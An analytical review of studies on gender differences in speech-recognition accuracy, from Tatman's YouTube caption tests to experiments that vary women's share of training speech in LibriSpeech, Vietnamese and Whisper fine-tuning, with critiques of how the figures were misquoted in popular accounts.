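The best-known numbers come from Tatman's first test of YouTube captions. Tatman checked more than 1,500 words by hand across 50 videos, according to Larson's 2016 news story, *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition*. The Eticas Foundation's *Gender bias in Google's speech recognition* reports that YouTube captioned 47% of words correctly for the average woman and 60% for the average man.

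Tatman told readers that the effect was large, with a Cohen's d of 0.7. This statistic is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A 13-point difference with a d of 0.7 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 19 points, so speakers of the same gender differed a great deal from one another. If accuracy follows a bell curve in each group, the chance that a randomly chosen man has more accurate captions than a randomly chosen woman is

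$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.495) \approx 0.69$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the "almost 70% chance" that Larson quotes. In the other 31% of pairs, the woman's captions would be more accurate.

Both numbers changed meaning as people repeated them. Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *You've gone ultrasonic again* (2019), describes Google's software as "70% more likely to accurately recognise male speech than female speech". The 70% originally described pairs of people, but the book applies it to speech. The Fix Podcast's *Invisible Women*, an introduction to an interview with Criado Perez, repeats the figure and adds that speech software "is trained on recordings of male voices", without mentioning recordings of women.

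The 13 points had a similar fate. Lobel (2022), in *The Equality Machine*, wrote that Google's software is "13 percent more accurate for men" than for women. Tatman had already written "13%" where "13 percentage points" would have been clearer, and ArnoldIT had turned this into "about 13 percent". The three versions imply quite different accuracies for men:

| Statement | Men's accuracy, if women's is 47% |
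|---|---|
| 13 percentage points higher (the measured gap) | 60% |
| 13% more accurate (Lobel) | 53% |
| 70% more likely to be recognised (Criado Perez) | 80% |

In relative terms, the captions had 28% more correct words for men than for women, and a third more wrong words for women than for men (53% against 40%). Lobel's version therefore understates the gap Tatman measured, while Criado Perez's greatly overstates it. Lobel also described the product in the present tense six years after the test, although Google had kept updating it, and blamed "partial training data" without giving any figures for what the data contained.

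### Google's reply

Google's representative told Larson that the sample seemed small and that nobody had explained how Tatman chose the videos or how many speakers they included. The company said it trained its technology on speakers of different genders, ages and accents. It also cited its own 2015 research, in which a Google recogniser had a 10% lower WER for women than for men.

*Large Vocabulary Automatic Speech Recognition for Children*, by Liao, Pundak and colleagues, describes a recogniser built for YouTube Kids, an app for children, but meant to work for parents too. To see who it served well, the researchers had three people listen to each of about 28,000 spoken searches from their adult test set and judge whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. All three agreed on 93% of the searches. Liao and colleagues noted that recognisers supposedly do better on men, "but here we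 have the opposite".

The 10% is probably a relative difference. The WER on the whole test set was about 12.5%, so the gap would be a little over one percentage point. This result bears on under-representation more directly than anything in Tatman's work. The listeners judged 62% of the searches to come from men and 25% from women. Google drew its adult training data from the same kind of search traffic, so women probably supplied far fewer of those recordings than men did, yet the recogniser made fewer errors on women's speech.

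Google had added 1.9 million children's recordings to 2.6 million from the adult sample. Women's voices are closer in pitch to children's than men's are, so the extra recordings may have improved accuracy for women. Adding them only lowered the WER on the adult test set from 12.6% to 12.5%, so they can't have helped women much unless another group lost accuracy. Liao and colleagues don't give women's and men's error rates for the version without the children's speech, which would show whether the recordings helped women.

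The women's figure also leaves out some voices that were hard to recognise. Listeners disagreed over whether the speaker was a man or a woman in 2.5% of searches, and the recogniser did surprisingly badly on these. Putting them in a separate category could make the results look better for both genders, but more so for women, because these searches equal 10% of the number of women's searches and only 4% of the men's.

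Google's response does not refute Tatman's finding, because Google had tested a different recogniser on short search queries, while Tatman had tested YouTube's captions. Voice search could easily have worked better for women in the same year that captions worked better for men. But Google's criticism of the sample was fair, and Tatman's next publication supplied the missing details.

### Eighty speakers reading a word list

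Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used videos from the "accent tag", an internet craze in which people say where they come from, read out a list of words and answer questions about vocabulary. Tatman searched YouTube for the names of the craze and a region, and kept only videos with automatic captions. The sample had eight men and eight women from each of five places: California, Georgia, New England (Maine and New Hampshire), New Zealand and Scotland. A listener with phonetic training checked the captions by hand, and Tatman calculated a WER for each of the 80 speakers.

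Tatman scored only the word lists. The full list has 62 entries, including "caramel", "lawyer", "pecan" and "route", all chosen because English speakers pronounce them in different ways. This makes the list a good test of whether the recogniser copes with different pronunciations. But a recogniser normally also uses context, since "water" is a likely word after "a glass of", and a list of unrelated words provides none. Tatman acknowledges that this made the task particularly hard. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well YouTube captioned ordinary videos.

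Women had a higher WER than men, with t(78) = −3.5 and p < 0.01. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, 80 speakers minus two group means, so the test treats each person as one observation. (The minus sign reflects only the order of subtraction.) This avoids the weakness in the study by Ali and colleagues. The text doesn't give the average WER for either gender, but for two groups of 40 the t value can be converted into an effect size:

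$$d = |t|\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{40}} = 3.5 \times 0.224 \approx 0.78$$

Assuming a bell curve, as before, a randomly chosen man would have more accurate captions than a randomly chosen woman about 71% of the time. This is very close to the 2016 result, but the two samples may share some videos, so the second result may not be a fully independent confirmation.

Tatman also fitted a regression model with gender and dialect as predictors, allowing for differences between speakers and between years. The model included year because YouTube captions a video soon after its upload, and these uploads spanned five years. The measured gap is therefore an average over several versions of the recogniser, and it may have been wider in older or newer versions.

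Gender and dialect interacted, with the largest gaps between women and men in New Zealand and New England. The captions were not reliably more accurate for women in any region. Each region had only eight women and eight men, so the regional estimates are very uncertain. By the formula of Herron and colleagues, a gap must be at least about 1.4 standard deviations to be detected reliably with groups of that size.

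Scottish speakers had the highest error rates of the five groups. Tatman argues that the small number of Scottish speakers can't be the reason, since New Zealand has about 80% of Scotland's population and had the second-lowest WER. This rules out population size as the explanation, but training data could still be the cause, because Google might have had plenty of recordings from New Zealand and few from Scotland.

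New Zealand's results also make it less clear that scarce data caused the gender gap. The captions worked comparatively well there overall, yet the gap between women and men was one of the two widest. Scarcity could explain this only if the training recordings from New Zealand were mostly of men, or if women there pronounced these words in ways that were rare in the training data.

The sample leaves other explanations open too. Each speaker appears in one home recording, so the effect of a person's voice can't be separated from the effect of the microphone. If the women had worse microphones or read faster, that would make their captions less accurate. Tatman had little information about age, education or income, and chose not to guess anyone's race. People who post accent videos are volunteers and may not be typical of women or men in their region.

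### The pitch test

Women's voices are on average higher than men's, and earlier studies had found that recognisers do worse on high-pitched speech. Tatman ran a small experiment to test whether pitch explained the result. A woman with a standard American accent read the word list clearly into an ordinary headset in a quiet room. Her mean pitch was 192 Hz, slightly low for an American woman. Tatman then used software to raise and lower the pitch in steps of 20 Hz, up to 60 Hz in each direction, and uploaded all seven versions, including the original, to YouTube for captioning. Their mean pitches ranged from about 132 to 252 Hz.

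The captions had 9 errors in 434 words, a WER of about 2% (the paper prints .002, which would be 0.2%), and pitch had no significant effect. With about one error per recording, an effect of pitch would have been hard to detect. Tatman raises this possible explanation and calls for a larger test with more voices. The experiment doesn't show whether pitch matters in noisy recordings or for speakers whose speech the captions already transcribe poorly. It also changed only the pitch of one woman's voice, so it didn't test other possible differences between women's and men's speech, such as loudness, which Tatman suggests as an alternative cause.

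Google's own data, for a different recogniser, point the same way. Liao and colleagues found that WER was fairly flat for searches with an average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz, which includes most men's and women's voices, and rose only at the extremes. Criado Perez, by contrast, describes her mother's car failing five times to understand a command and succeeding as soon as she lowered her voice. The story is weak evidence about pitch, because people who are asked to repeat themselves in a lower voice may also speak more slowly or clearly.

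### No reliable gap on YouTube or Bing

Later in 2017, Tatman and Kasten published *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, which tested YouTube's captions and Bing Speech, a Microsoft recogniser, on speakers of four American dialects. Neither product had a reliably different WER for women and men. Tatman and Kasten note that this differs from Tatman's earlier result for YouTube.

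YouTube's error rates differed reliably by dialect and race, and were lowest for speakers of General American and for white speakers. Bing's error rates also varied by dialect and race, but not by enough to rule out chance. The dialect gap thus reappeared on YouTube, but the gender gap did not.

"No reliable difference" doesn't mean that the error rates were equal, because a real gap can go undetected in a small sample. There may also have been a gap in the earlier sample but not in this one. The new sample had only American speakers, whereas New Zealand had one of the two largest gender gaps in the earlier study. Google may also have improved the captions, since some of the older videos dated from years before. Any of these would explain why the two studies differ. Together, the studies rule out treating the 2016 figures as a stable property of Google's software, as Lobel still did five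 years later.

### Why the training data remain a guess

Tatman attributed the gaps in the 80-speaker study to imbalanced training data. Human listeners can learn to understand any dialect if they hear enough of it, so Tatman argued that no dialect is inherently harder to recognise. Nor are women's voices, since other researchers had built recognisers with lower error rates for female speakers. Tatman concluded that the cause was probably in the system, because the people who choose training recordings had often paid little attention to who was speaking.

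This explanation is reasonable, and Tatman presents it as a "supposition" that nobody outside Google can check, because the system is proprietary. But the argument about exposure works better for dialect than for gender. A listener in California may rarely hear a Scottish accent, whereas nearly everyone grows up hearing both women and men. Some recognisers do better on women, but this shows only that a gap in men's favour is avoidable. A developer might avoid it by training on more women's speech, processing the sound differently or using a larger model.

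Biometric Update's *Gender equality in speech recognition inherently challenging* describes a blog post by Delip Rao, co-founder of a speech technology company. Rao argued that physical differences between voices make it hard to recognise women and men equally well, and that mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a common way of summarising sound for a recogniser, often make the problem worse. If these differences were the main cause, a recogniser could make more errors on women even if women supplied half of its training data. The Google recogniser that did better on women is evidence against any strong version of this view, though women could still be at a disadvantage with other products or in noisier conditions.

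Google's statement that it trained on speakers of different genders doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it would be true whether women supplied 5% of the speech or 50%. The public speech collections that Tatman mentions, some of which contain fewer women than men, don't help either, because Google had its own data.

An outside tester can narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Recording everyone with the same microphone would remove one alternative explanation, and adding noise to women's and men's recordings would test another. But the tester can't learn women's share of the training speech this way. Comparing old and new versions of a product doesn't isolate the effect of that share either, because a company may change the data, the model and the sound processing in the same update. Researchers who train a recogniser themselves can know the share. Adda-Decker and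 Lamel were among those who did so before 2017, and they found lower error rates for women.

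## Measurements on research recognisers with known training data

In studies of recognisers with known training data, error rates were lower for women than for men in American English, French and Dutch, higher for women in a second French study, and about the same in Mandarin.

### Women's share of common corpora

Men make up 438 of the 630 speakers (69.5%) in TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*. Each speaker read ten sentences, so men also supply 69.5% of the recordings. Other corpora are more balanced. The Dutch and Mandarin figures below come from *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* (Feng, Halpern and colleagues, 2023).

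| Corpus | Type of speech | Women's share of speakers | Women's share of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | English, read sentences | 30% | 30% (of sentences) |
| French broadcasts | Radio and television | 33% | 23% |
| Spoken Dutch Corpus, Netherlands recordings | Mixed, from read to telephone speech | 41% | 46% |
| LibriSpeech | English audiobooks | Close to half | Close to half |
| MagicData | Mandarin, read | 53% | 54% |

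In the French data, the average woman spoke for less time than the average man, while in the Dutch data she spoke for longer.

For many other corpora, it is hard to find out even how many of the speakers are women. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2020), in *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources*, surveyed a large public collection of speech data and had trouble finding gender information. Where they found it, the gender balance depended on the task, how much data the language had, and whether the speech was recorded for the corpus.

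### Why men had more errors in telephone conversations

Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005), in *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, tested recognition of broadcasts and telephone conversations in French and American English. They used three to seven hours of speech for each combination of language and speech type, 20 hours in all. Women's WER was consistently lower than men's, by 0.7 to 7% depending on the combination.

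To find out why, Adda-Decker and Lamel examined how women and men speak, including the pronunciations in 4,000 hours of training recordings. Women used standard pronunciations more consistently, while men used more filled pauses, such as "um" and "uh", and repeated themselves more. They also suggested that more of the men in the broadcasts were not professional speakers, and that women speak more correctly because of their traditional role in teaching children language. The last suggestion is a guess about society that can't be confirmed from recognition errors.

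Hesitation can explain men's higher error rate only if it causes errors. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning tested this in *Which words are hard to recognize?* (2010), using two of the best recognisers of the time, one from the research institute SRI and its partners and one from Cambridge University. Both were trained on roughly 2,400 hours of American telephone conversations. The test set had 72 conversations involving 144 speakers.

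WER describes a whole transcript, so Goldwater and colleagues defined an error score for each spoken word:

$$\text{IWER}(w) = \text{del}(w) + \text{sub}(w) + a \cdot \text{ins}(w)$$

The first term is 1 if the recogniser deleted the word, the second is 1 if it replaced the word, and each is 0 otherwise. The third counts the words inserted on either side of it, and the constant a is chosen so that the average over all words equals the ordinary WER.

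Recognition errors rose much more around some hesitations than others. On the SRI recogniser, the average error rate was 18.2%, but it was 32.2% for words just before a broken-off word and 28.4% for words that the speaker went on to repeat. Words next to a filled pause, such as "um", did no worse than average. People tend to draw out the words around these pauses, and words that last longer are easier to recognise. Once the researchers allowed for duration, words just before a filled pause did have more errors.

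Men had higher error rates on both recognisers, 19.8% against 16.7% on SRI's and 18.1% against 15.3% on Cambridge's. To see how much of this came from the way men spoke, Goldwater and colleagues fitted a model of the probability p that a word had an error:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + u_{\text{speaker}} + v_{\text{word}}$$

The $x_j$ include gender, nearby hesitations, the word's duration and loudness, and how predictable it was. The model's last two terms allow some people and words to be harder to recognise for reasons the researchers didn't measure. In this model, gender no longer had a significant effect on the Cambridge recogniser's errors. On SRI's recogniser, men's odds of an error were 1.2 times women's, and the p-value for gender rose from below 0.0001 to 0.04. Goldwater and colleagues concluded that hesitation and word duration account for much of the gap.

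The odds ratios support this less strongly than the p-values do. Men's odds of an error on the SRI recogniser were about 1.23 times women's when calculated from the raw error rates, and the adjusted figure of 1.2 is hardly lower. The controls probably removed more of the gap than these figures imply, because the adjusted figure is for a given speaker and word, and such an odds ratio is usually somewhat larger than the same effect averaged over everyone. Much of the change in significance probably comes from the change of test. The first test shuffled individual words as if all 71,579 were independent, while the second allowed for lasting differences between the 144 speakers.

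Those differences were large, and individual speakers' error rates on the two recognisers had a correlation of 0.92. If error rates among speakers of the same gender had a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 3-point gap reliably would take about 175 people of each gender, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Finding no gender effect on the Cambridge recogniser is therefore weak evidence that the gap had closed.

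The model is more useful for checking whether women's more fluent speech hid a disadvantage. If it did, women should have had more errors than comparable men after controlling for fluency. Neither recogniser showed this. However, both used separate acoustic models for women and men, which removes any conflict over shared parameters in that part of the system. A recogniser with one acoustic model for everyone might give a different result.

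Controlling for hesitation also doesn't make the gap any smaller for users. A man who repeats himself often still gets a worse transcript.

### French broadcasts with few women

The French study with the opposite result used much less balanced data. For *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of radio and television, in which women had 22.57% of the speaking time. They tested it on another 70 hours and calculated a WER for each speaker in each episode. The mean WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

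The researchers then divided speakers by role. They classed anyone with more than 1% of both the speaking turns and the speaking time in a programme as a presenter ("anchor"), and anyone with less than 1% of both as an occasional speaker. They also separated prepared speech, mostly news, from spontaneous speech, mostly debates and entertainment.

| Test speech | Women, mean WER | Men, mean WER | Women, median | Men, median |
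|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.9% | 34.3% | 29% | 25% |
| Presenters | – | – | 21% | 21% |
| Occasional speakers | 49.04% | 38.56% | 39% | 29% |
| Prepared | – | – | 18% | 21% |
| Spontaneous | 61.29% | 46.51% | 61% | 37% |

The overall gap was 8.6 points by the mean but 4 by the median, because some speakers had extremely high error rates. There was no significant gap among presenters. On prepared speech, women's median was 3 points lower than men's, with a p-value of 0.005. The study reports this as no difference because it used a threshold of 0.001, but by the usual threshold of 0.05 women did significantly better. Some people appear in several episodes, so the data are less independent than these tests assume.

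The direction of the gap also varied by programme. Women had a lower average WER than men on the African news programme Africa1 Infos and on La Place du Village, and a higher one on Un Temps de Pauchon and Le Masque et la Plume. Only about 14 of the 70 test hours were spontaneous speech, so a test set with a different mix of programmes could have given a much smaller gap, or none.

Every row of the table describes the same recogniser, and women's share of its training data was 22.57%. That small share therefore can't fully explain a gap that appears in some rows and not in others. Nor is the gap larger in the role where women's share was smaller. Women had 20.89% of presenters' speaking time in the training data and 25.00% of occasional speakers', yet the gap appeared among the occasional speakers.

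A small share could still do harm in combination with something else, and Garnerin and colleagues propose a way this might happen. Their recogniser adjusts to each voice by applying a linear transformation to the acoustic features x,

$$x' = Ax + b$$

with A and b estimated from that person's own speech. If the training data are three-quarters men's speech, women's voices start further from what the model expects. A presenter who talks for a long time supplies enough speech for a good estimate of A and b, which could close the distance. An occasional speaker may not.

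This would explain why presenters had no gap. If so, a gap should appear among presenters if the researchers switched the adjustment off, a test they suggested but did not run. Unlike occasional speakers, presenters are also professionals who speak clearly, and the recogniser may have learned from some of their voices because one programme, RFI Infos, supplied both training and test recordings.

The training data contained no spontaneous speech, which helps explain why the recogniser did badly on it for all speakers but doesn't by itself explain why it did so much worse for women than for men. Women's smaller share of the data might have left the recogniser less able to handle unfamiliar kinds of women's speech. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the women in these programmes had noisier recordings or more interrupted speech.

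### Dutch and Mandarin

A Dutch recogniser made more errors on men's speech than on women's, even though men supplied more of its training data. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained it for *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, using the Dutch corpus in the table above, which contains speech from 1,185 women and 1,678 men aged 18 to 65. They tested it on similar recordings and on a second corpus of speech from children, teenagers, people over 65 and non-native speakers.

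| Test speech | Women's WER | Men's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Telephone conversations | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| Native speakers reading aloud | 24.4% | 28.1% |
| Native speakers talking to a machine | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Non-native speakers reading aloud | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| Non-native speakers talking to a machine | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The broadcast test set has one woman and three men, so its result is almost no evidence about gender. The telephone test had 12 women and 13 men. Feng and colleagues write that women did better in every age group and both speaking styles, but their figures include two exceptions. Non-native women reading aloud had a WER of 57.3%, against 56.1% for the men, and girls talking to a machine did 0.2 points worse than boys. The widest gap was 5.6 points, among people over 65 reading aloud.

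In the 2023 study, the researchers repeated the work with two newer designs, a hybrid with separate acoustic and language models and a single end-to-end network. They used one WER per speaker to test whether the gaps were significant. Of 20 comparisons, six had a p-value below 0.05. Five of these favoured women, all among teenagers and older adults, and the sixth favoured boys over girls. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, and none of the six would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. Taken together, the results still suggest more errors for men, particularly with the end-to-end network, which had four of the five significant gaps in women's favour.

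The two designs used the same training recordings, so women's share of the training data can't explain the difference between them. The researchers also didn't find particular sounds that caused trouble for men. Four of the five worst-recognised sounds were the same for women and men.

For Mandarin, women supplied 367 hours of the training speech and men 313. Feng and colleagues measured errors per written character instead of per word, and women's error rate was 0.4 points lower with both designs. Neither difference was significant, but the test set had only 78 speakers, and 0.4 points is not negligible when overall error is only about 3%. The Mandarin test recordings came from the same corpus as the training data, while most of the Dutch ones did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar conditions may harm recognition of men's speech more than women's.

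In the French study, unfamiliar speech worsened recognition more for women than for men. The two results could both hold if hesitation and loose pronunciation put men at a disadvantage when the training data are nearly balanced, but a shortage of women's speech outweighs this when the imbalance is large. This is only a possibility, because there are just two studies and they also differ in language, design and test speech.

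Feng and colleagues conclude that the gender shares in the training data "could not explain the gender bias". This is right for the gap they found, because the recogniser did worse on men, who supplied more of the data. But the result doesn't rule out an effect of gender shares. Women supplied 46% of the Dutch speech (193 hours), so they were only slightly under-represented, and the recogniser might have done even better on women if it had been trained on more of their speech.

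Reviews of these studies disagree about which gender the gaps favour overall. Feng and colleagues describe the published gaps as "predominantly favoring female speakers", whereas *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) describes them as "usually favoring male" speakers. Both cite Tatman's YouTube study and the French broadcast study as examples of gaps favouring men, and Adda-Decker and Lamel as an example of one favouring women. They differ mostly in which other studies they include, and counting studies doesn't measure how often recognisers fail women.

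### Acoustic causes

Women's and men's voices differ physically, and these differences could affect a recogniser in two ways. The first concerns the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips. In a neutral vowel it behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, with its lowest resonance at

$$F_1 = \frac{c}{4L}$$

where c is the speed of sound and L the length of the tube. A typical man's vocal tract is about 17 cm long, which gives a resonance near 500 Hz. A typical woman's is about 14.5 cm long, which gives one near 590 Hz. Recognisers identify vowels largely by these resonances, so a model trained mainly on men may misread women's vowels.

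This problem depends on the training data, but engineers can reduce it without collecting more data. *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias in Dutch End-to-End Speech* (2023) applies vocal tract length normalisation, which rescales the frequency axis for each speaker before the recogniser processes the sound. In the example above, multiplying the woman's frequencies by 0.85 would bring her resonance down to 500 Hz. Both recognisers that Goldwater and colleagues studied used this technique, which is another reason they might not have done worse on women even with unbalanced training data.

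The second difference is pitch. A voice has energy only at multiples of its pitch, so a voice at 200 Hz has energy at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, while a voice at 110 Hz has components almost twice as close together. The wider spacing makes the resonances of a high voice harder to locate, however much women's speech the training data contain. Goldwater and colleagues and Feng and colleagues tested recognisers that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which are said to make this problem worse, but these recognisers still did better on women overall. If high pitch reduced accuracy, other advantages outweighed the effect. Tatman's small test on one voice found no effect of pitch.

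Physical differences can also favour women. Goldwater and colleagues point out that women tend to make their vowels more distinct, which makes speech easier to understand. That difference may be partly habit and partly anatomy, so acoustic and speaking-style explanations can overlap.

### What a correlation can separate from training share

Women's share of the training data is fixed for any one recogniser, so analysing its test errors cannot estimate the effect of a different share. Such an analysis can only show whether something else accounts for the gender gap in errors, and it works best for causes that vary a lot among people of the same gender.

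| Possible cause | Can test errors separate it from women's training share? |
|---|---|
| Hesitations, repetitions and short words | Largely, because researchers can compare women's and men's words in similar contexts |
| Prepared or spontaneous speech | Partly, by comparing genders within each style, but a small share may do more harm in an unfamiliar style |
| Professional training | Partly, if professionals and others speak for similar lengths of time |
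| Amount of speech per person | Partly, by comparing people with similar amounts, and better by switching off the adjustment to each voice |
| Vocal-tract length and pitch | Hardly, because they differ so consistently between women and men |

The French study shows the difficulty with the middle rows. Presenters were more practised than occasional speakers and also gave the recogniser more speech to adjust to, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effects of these differences. Researchers could compare professionals and amateurs who both spoke only briefly, but Garnerin and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

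There is some overlap in pitch between men and women, because a few women have low voices and a few men have high ones. Goldwater and colleagues measured each speaker's pitch relative to the average for that speaker's gender, so they did not use this overlap to explain the gender gap. Any effect of the average pitch difference stayed in the model's gender term, which could reflect anatomy, pronunciation or each gender's share of the training data, and the model can't separate these causes.

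Women supplied 23% of the speech in the French training data, and the French recogniser was less accurate for women than for men. The Dutch recogniser, with 46%, was more accurate for women, and the Mandarin one, with 54%, was about equally accurate for both. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of women's share of the training data, because the recognisers, languages and test recordings also differed. To isolate it, researchers have to retrain the same recogniser on different proportions of women's speech and test it on the same people, as later studies did with LibriSpeech.

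## Experiments that change women's share of the training speech

Few researchers have varied women's share of a recogniser's training speech. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier found higher error rates for women in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, then varied women's share of training speech from LibriSpeech in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (2021). They built three training sets of 3,816 audiobooks each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the books. The three sets overlap as much as possible, sharing 60% of their books. Two smaller sets had 2,671 books each, one read only by men and the other only by women.

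The researchers trained a separate encoder-decoder network on each set. They tested all five networks on "test-clean", the easier of LibriSpeech's two test sets. It has 87 books read by 40 people who don't appear in the training data. Half of the 40 are women, according to *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026).

| Women's share of training books | Books | Women's WER | Men's WER | Women minus men (points) | p-value |
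|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 | below 0.000001 |
| 30% | 3,816 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 3,816 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 3,816 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 2,671 | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 | 0.11 |

The gap moves in women's favour each time women's share rises, as it should if that share matters. The error rates are less regular. Women's WER did not improve when their share rose from 30% to 50%, and men's was 8.3% whether men read 70% or 30% of the books. Overall WER did not differ significantly among the three larger sets (9.7%, 10.2% and 9.0%).

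Garnerin and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.01, so among the three mixed sets only the gap at 30% was significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the gap at 50% would be significant too. The tests also treat the 87 books as independent, although only 40 people read them. With 20 speakers of each gender, the sample-size formula given earlier implies that a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 between-speaker standard deviations or more. A significant gap at 30% and a non-significant one at 70% don't establish that the two gaps differ, which would need a separate test.

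The amount of speech mattered much more than women's share of it. With all 5,466 LibriSpeech training books, the same design had a mean WER of 4.2%, less than half of what it had with 3,816. (That is a steep rise for losing 30% of the data, so something else about the smaller runs may have differed as well.)

### Which speakers are in the training set

Garnerin and colleagues also tested how much results depend on which people are in the training set, even when the gender shares stay the same. They drew two additional gender-balanced sets at random. Mean WER was 9.3% with one and 7.7% with the other. This difference of about 1.7 points was significant and about as large as the gap between women and men within each set. Changing only the network's random starting values made no significant difference.

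Together with the original balanced set, that makes three recognisers trained on sets in which women read half the books. Their overall WERs are 10.2%, 9.3% and 7.7%, a range of 2.5 points, which is twice the range across the 30%, 50% and 70% sets. A researcher who trained one recogniser per share could easily mistake chance differences in the choice of speakers for an effect of gender balance. If training sets typically vary as much as these three do, a researcher would need about 26 per share to reliably detect a one-point change in overall WER. Larrazabal and colleagues used 20 random splits in their X-ray experiment, but most speech researchers have trained one model per condition.

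The gap between women and men varied less than the error rates did, because a good or bad draw tended to affect both groups. In the three balanced sets, the gap was 1.9, 2.1 and 1.5 points. The gaps at 30% and 70% women were just outside that range, in the expected directions. This is some evidence that moderate changes in women's share affect the gap, but there was only one training set at each of those two shares.

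The choice of test speakers also affects the results. In *Gender domain adaptation for automatic speech recognition*, Sokolov and Savchenko (2020) trained one recogniser on all of LibriSpeech, one on its male speakers and one on its female speakers, and tested all three on both LibriSpeech test sets. The harder set, "test-other", has 17 women and 16 men.

| Test speakers | Trained on everyone (960 hours) | Trained on men (496 hours) | Trained on women (465 hours) |
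|---|---|---|---|
| Women, test-clean | 4.6% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Men, test-clean | 4.0% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women, test-other | 9.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
| Men, test-other | 11.2% | 17.4% | 20.0% |

With the same training data, the recogniser trained on everyone did slightly worse on women than on men in test-clean and clearly better on women in test-other. Garnerin and colleagues analysed gender only on test-clean, so the higher WER they found for women, even when women read 70% of the training books, may be due to the particular speakers in that test set.

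Comparing the same speakers across training sets avoids this problem. Both women and men had a higher WER when the recogniser was trained on the other gender than when it was trained on their own. This was true in both test sets and in both of LibriSpeech's development sets, which engineers use for tuning. The difference ranged from 1.4 to 4.2 points for women and from 0.6 to 3.5 for men. Even so, in one development set the recogniser trained only on men had a lower WER for women (8.3%) than for men (8.9%).

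### A small Vietnamese corpus

An experiment with much less data also found that leaving a gender out of the training speech makes recognition worse for that gender. Leang, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Parameters for Vietnamese Gender-Independent ASR*, used 17 hours of speech from 14 women and 14 men. They trained recognisers on 12 men, on 12 women, or on six of each gender, always with about 2,800 recordings, and tested them on two other women and two other men. They repeated this seven times with different test speakers, so the results don't depend on one choice of speakers.

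| Training speakers | Women's WER | Men's WER |
|---|---|---|
| 12 men | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| 6 women and 6 men | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| 12 women | 9.8% | 13.4% |

These figures are for a standard set of 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. With equal numbers of women and men in training, WER was still higher for men. WER for women was also lower with the mixed training set than with a women-only one, so the men's recordings improved recognition of women's speech in a way that more women's recordings did not.

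The harm also depended on which acoustic features the software used. Leang and colleagues replaced the 13 coefficients with six, plus measures of how the resonances move over time and a rough measure of pitch. With the same men-only training recordings, women's WER fell from 16.0% to 12.6%, while men's hardly changed. Engineers can therefore reduce the harm of leaving out one gender without making new recordings, much as they can with vocal tract length normalisation.

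### Fine-tuning Whisper

ElGhazaly and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, compared eleven shares of women's speech from 0% to 100%, the most of any experiment here. They fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper small, a recogniser already trained on a great deal of speech, on sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on LibriSpeech's test-other set.

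| Women's share of fine-tuning recordings | Women's WER | Men's WER | Women minus men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 |
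| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 |

Fine-tuning on men's voices alone nearly closed the original gap, lowering women's WER by 3.2 points and men's by only 0.65. A shortage of women's voices is therefore a poor explanation for most of Whisper's gap on these recordings. The fine-tuning may instead have taught the model the style of audiobooks or LibriSpeech's transcription conventions, which would narrow the gap if the model had happened to make more errors of that kind on the women in this test set. With 10% women in the fine-tuning data, women's WER was 1.5 points lower than men's.

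Women's WER shows no trend across the eleven shares. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 0.15 points between 0% and 100%. Men's WER rises by about one point, in the expected direction, but the individual results are too scattered for this to mean much. Between 60% and 80%, for example, women's WER falls from 9.07% to 7.49% and then rises to 9.59%. Men's WER does much the same, which suggests that some runs went better than others for both men and women.

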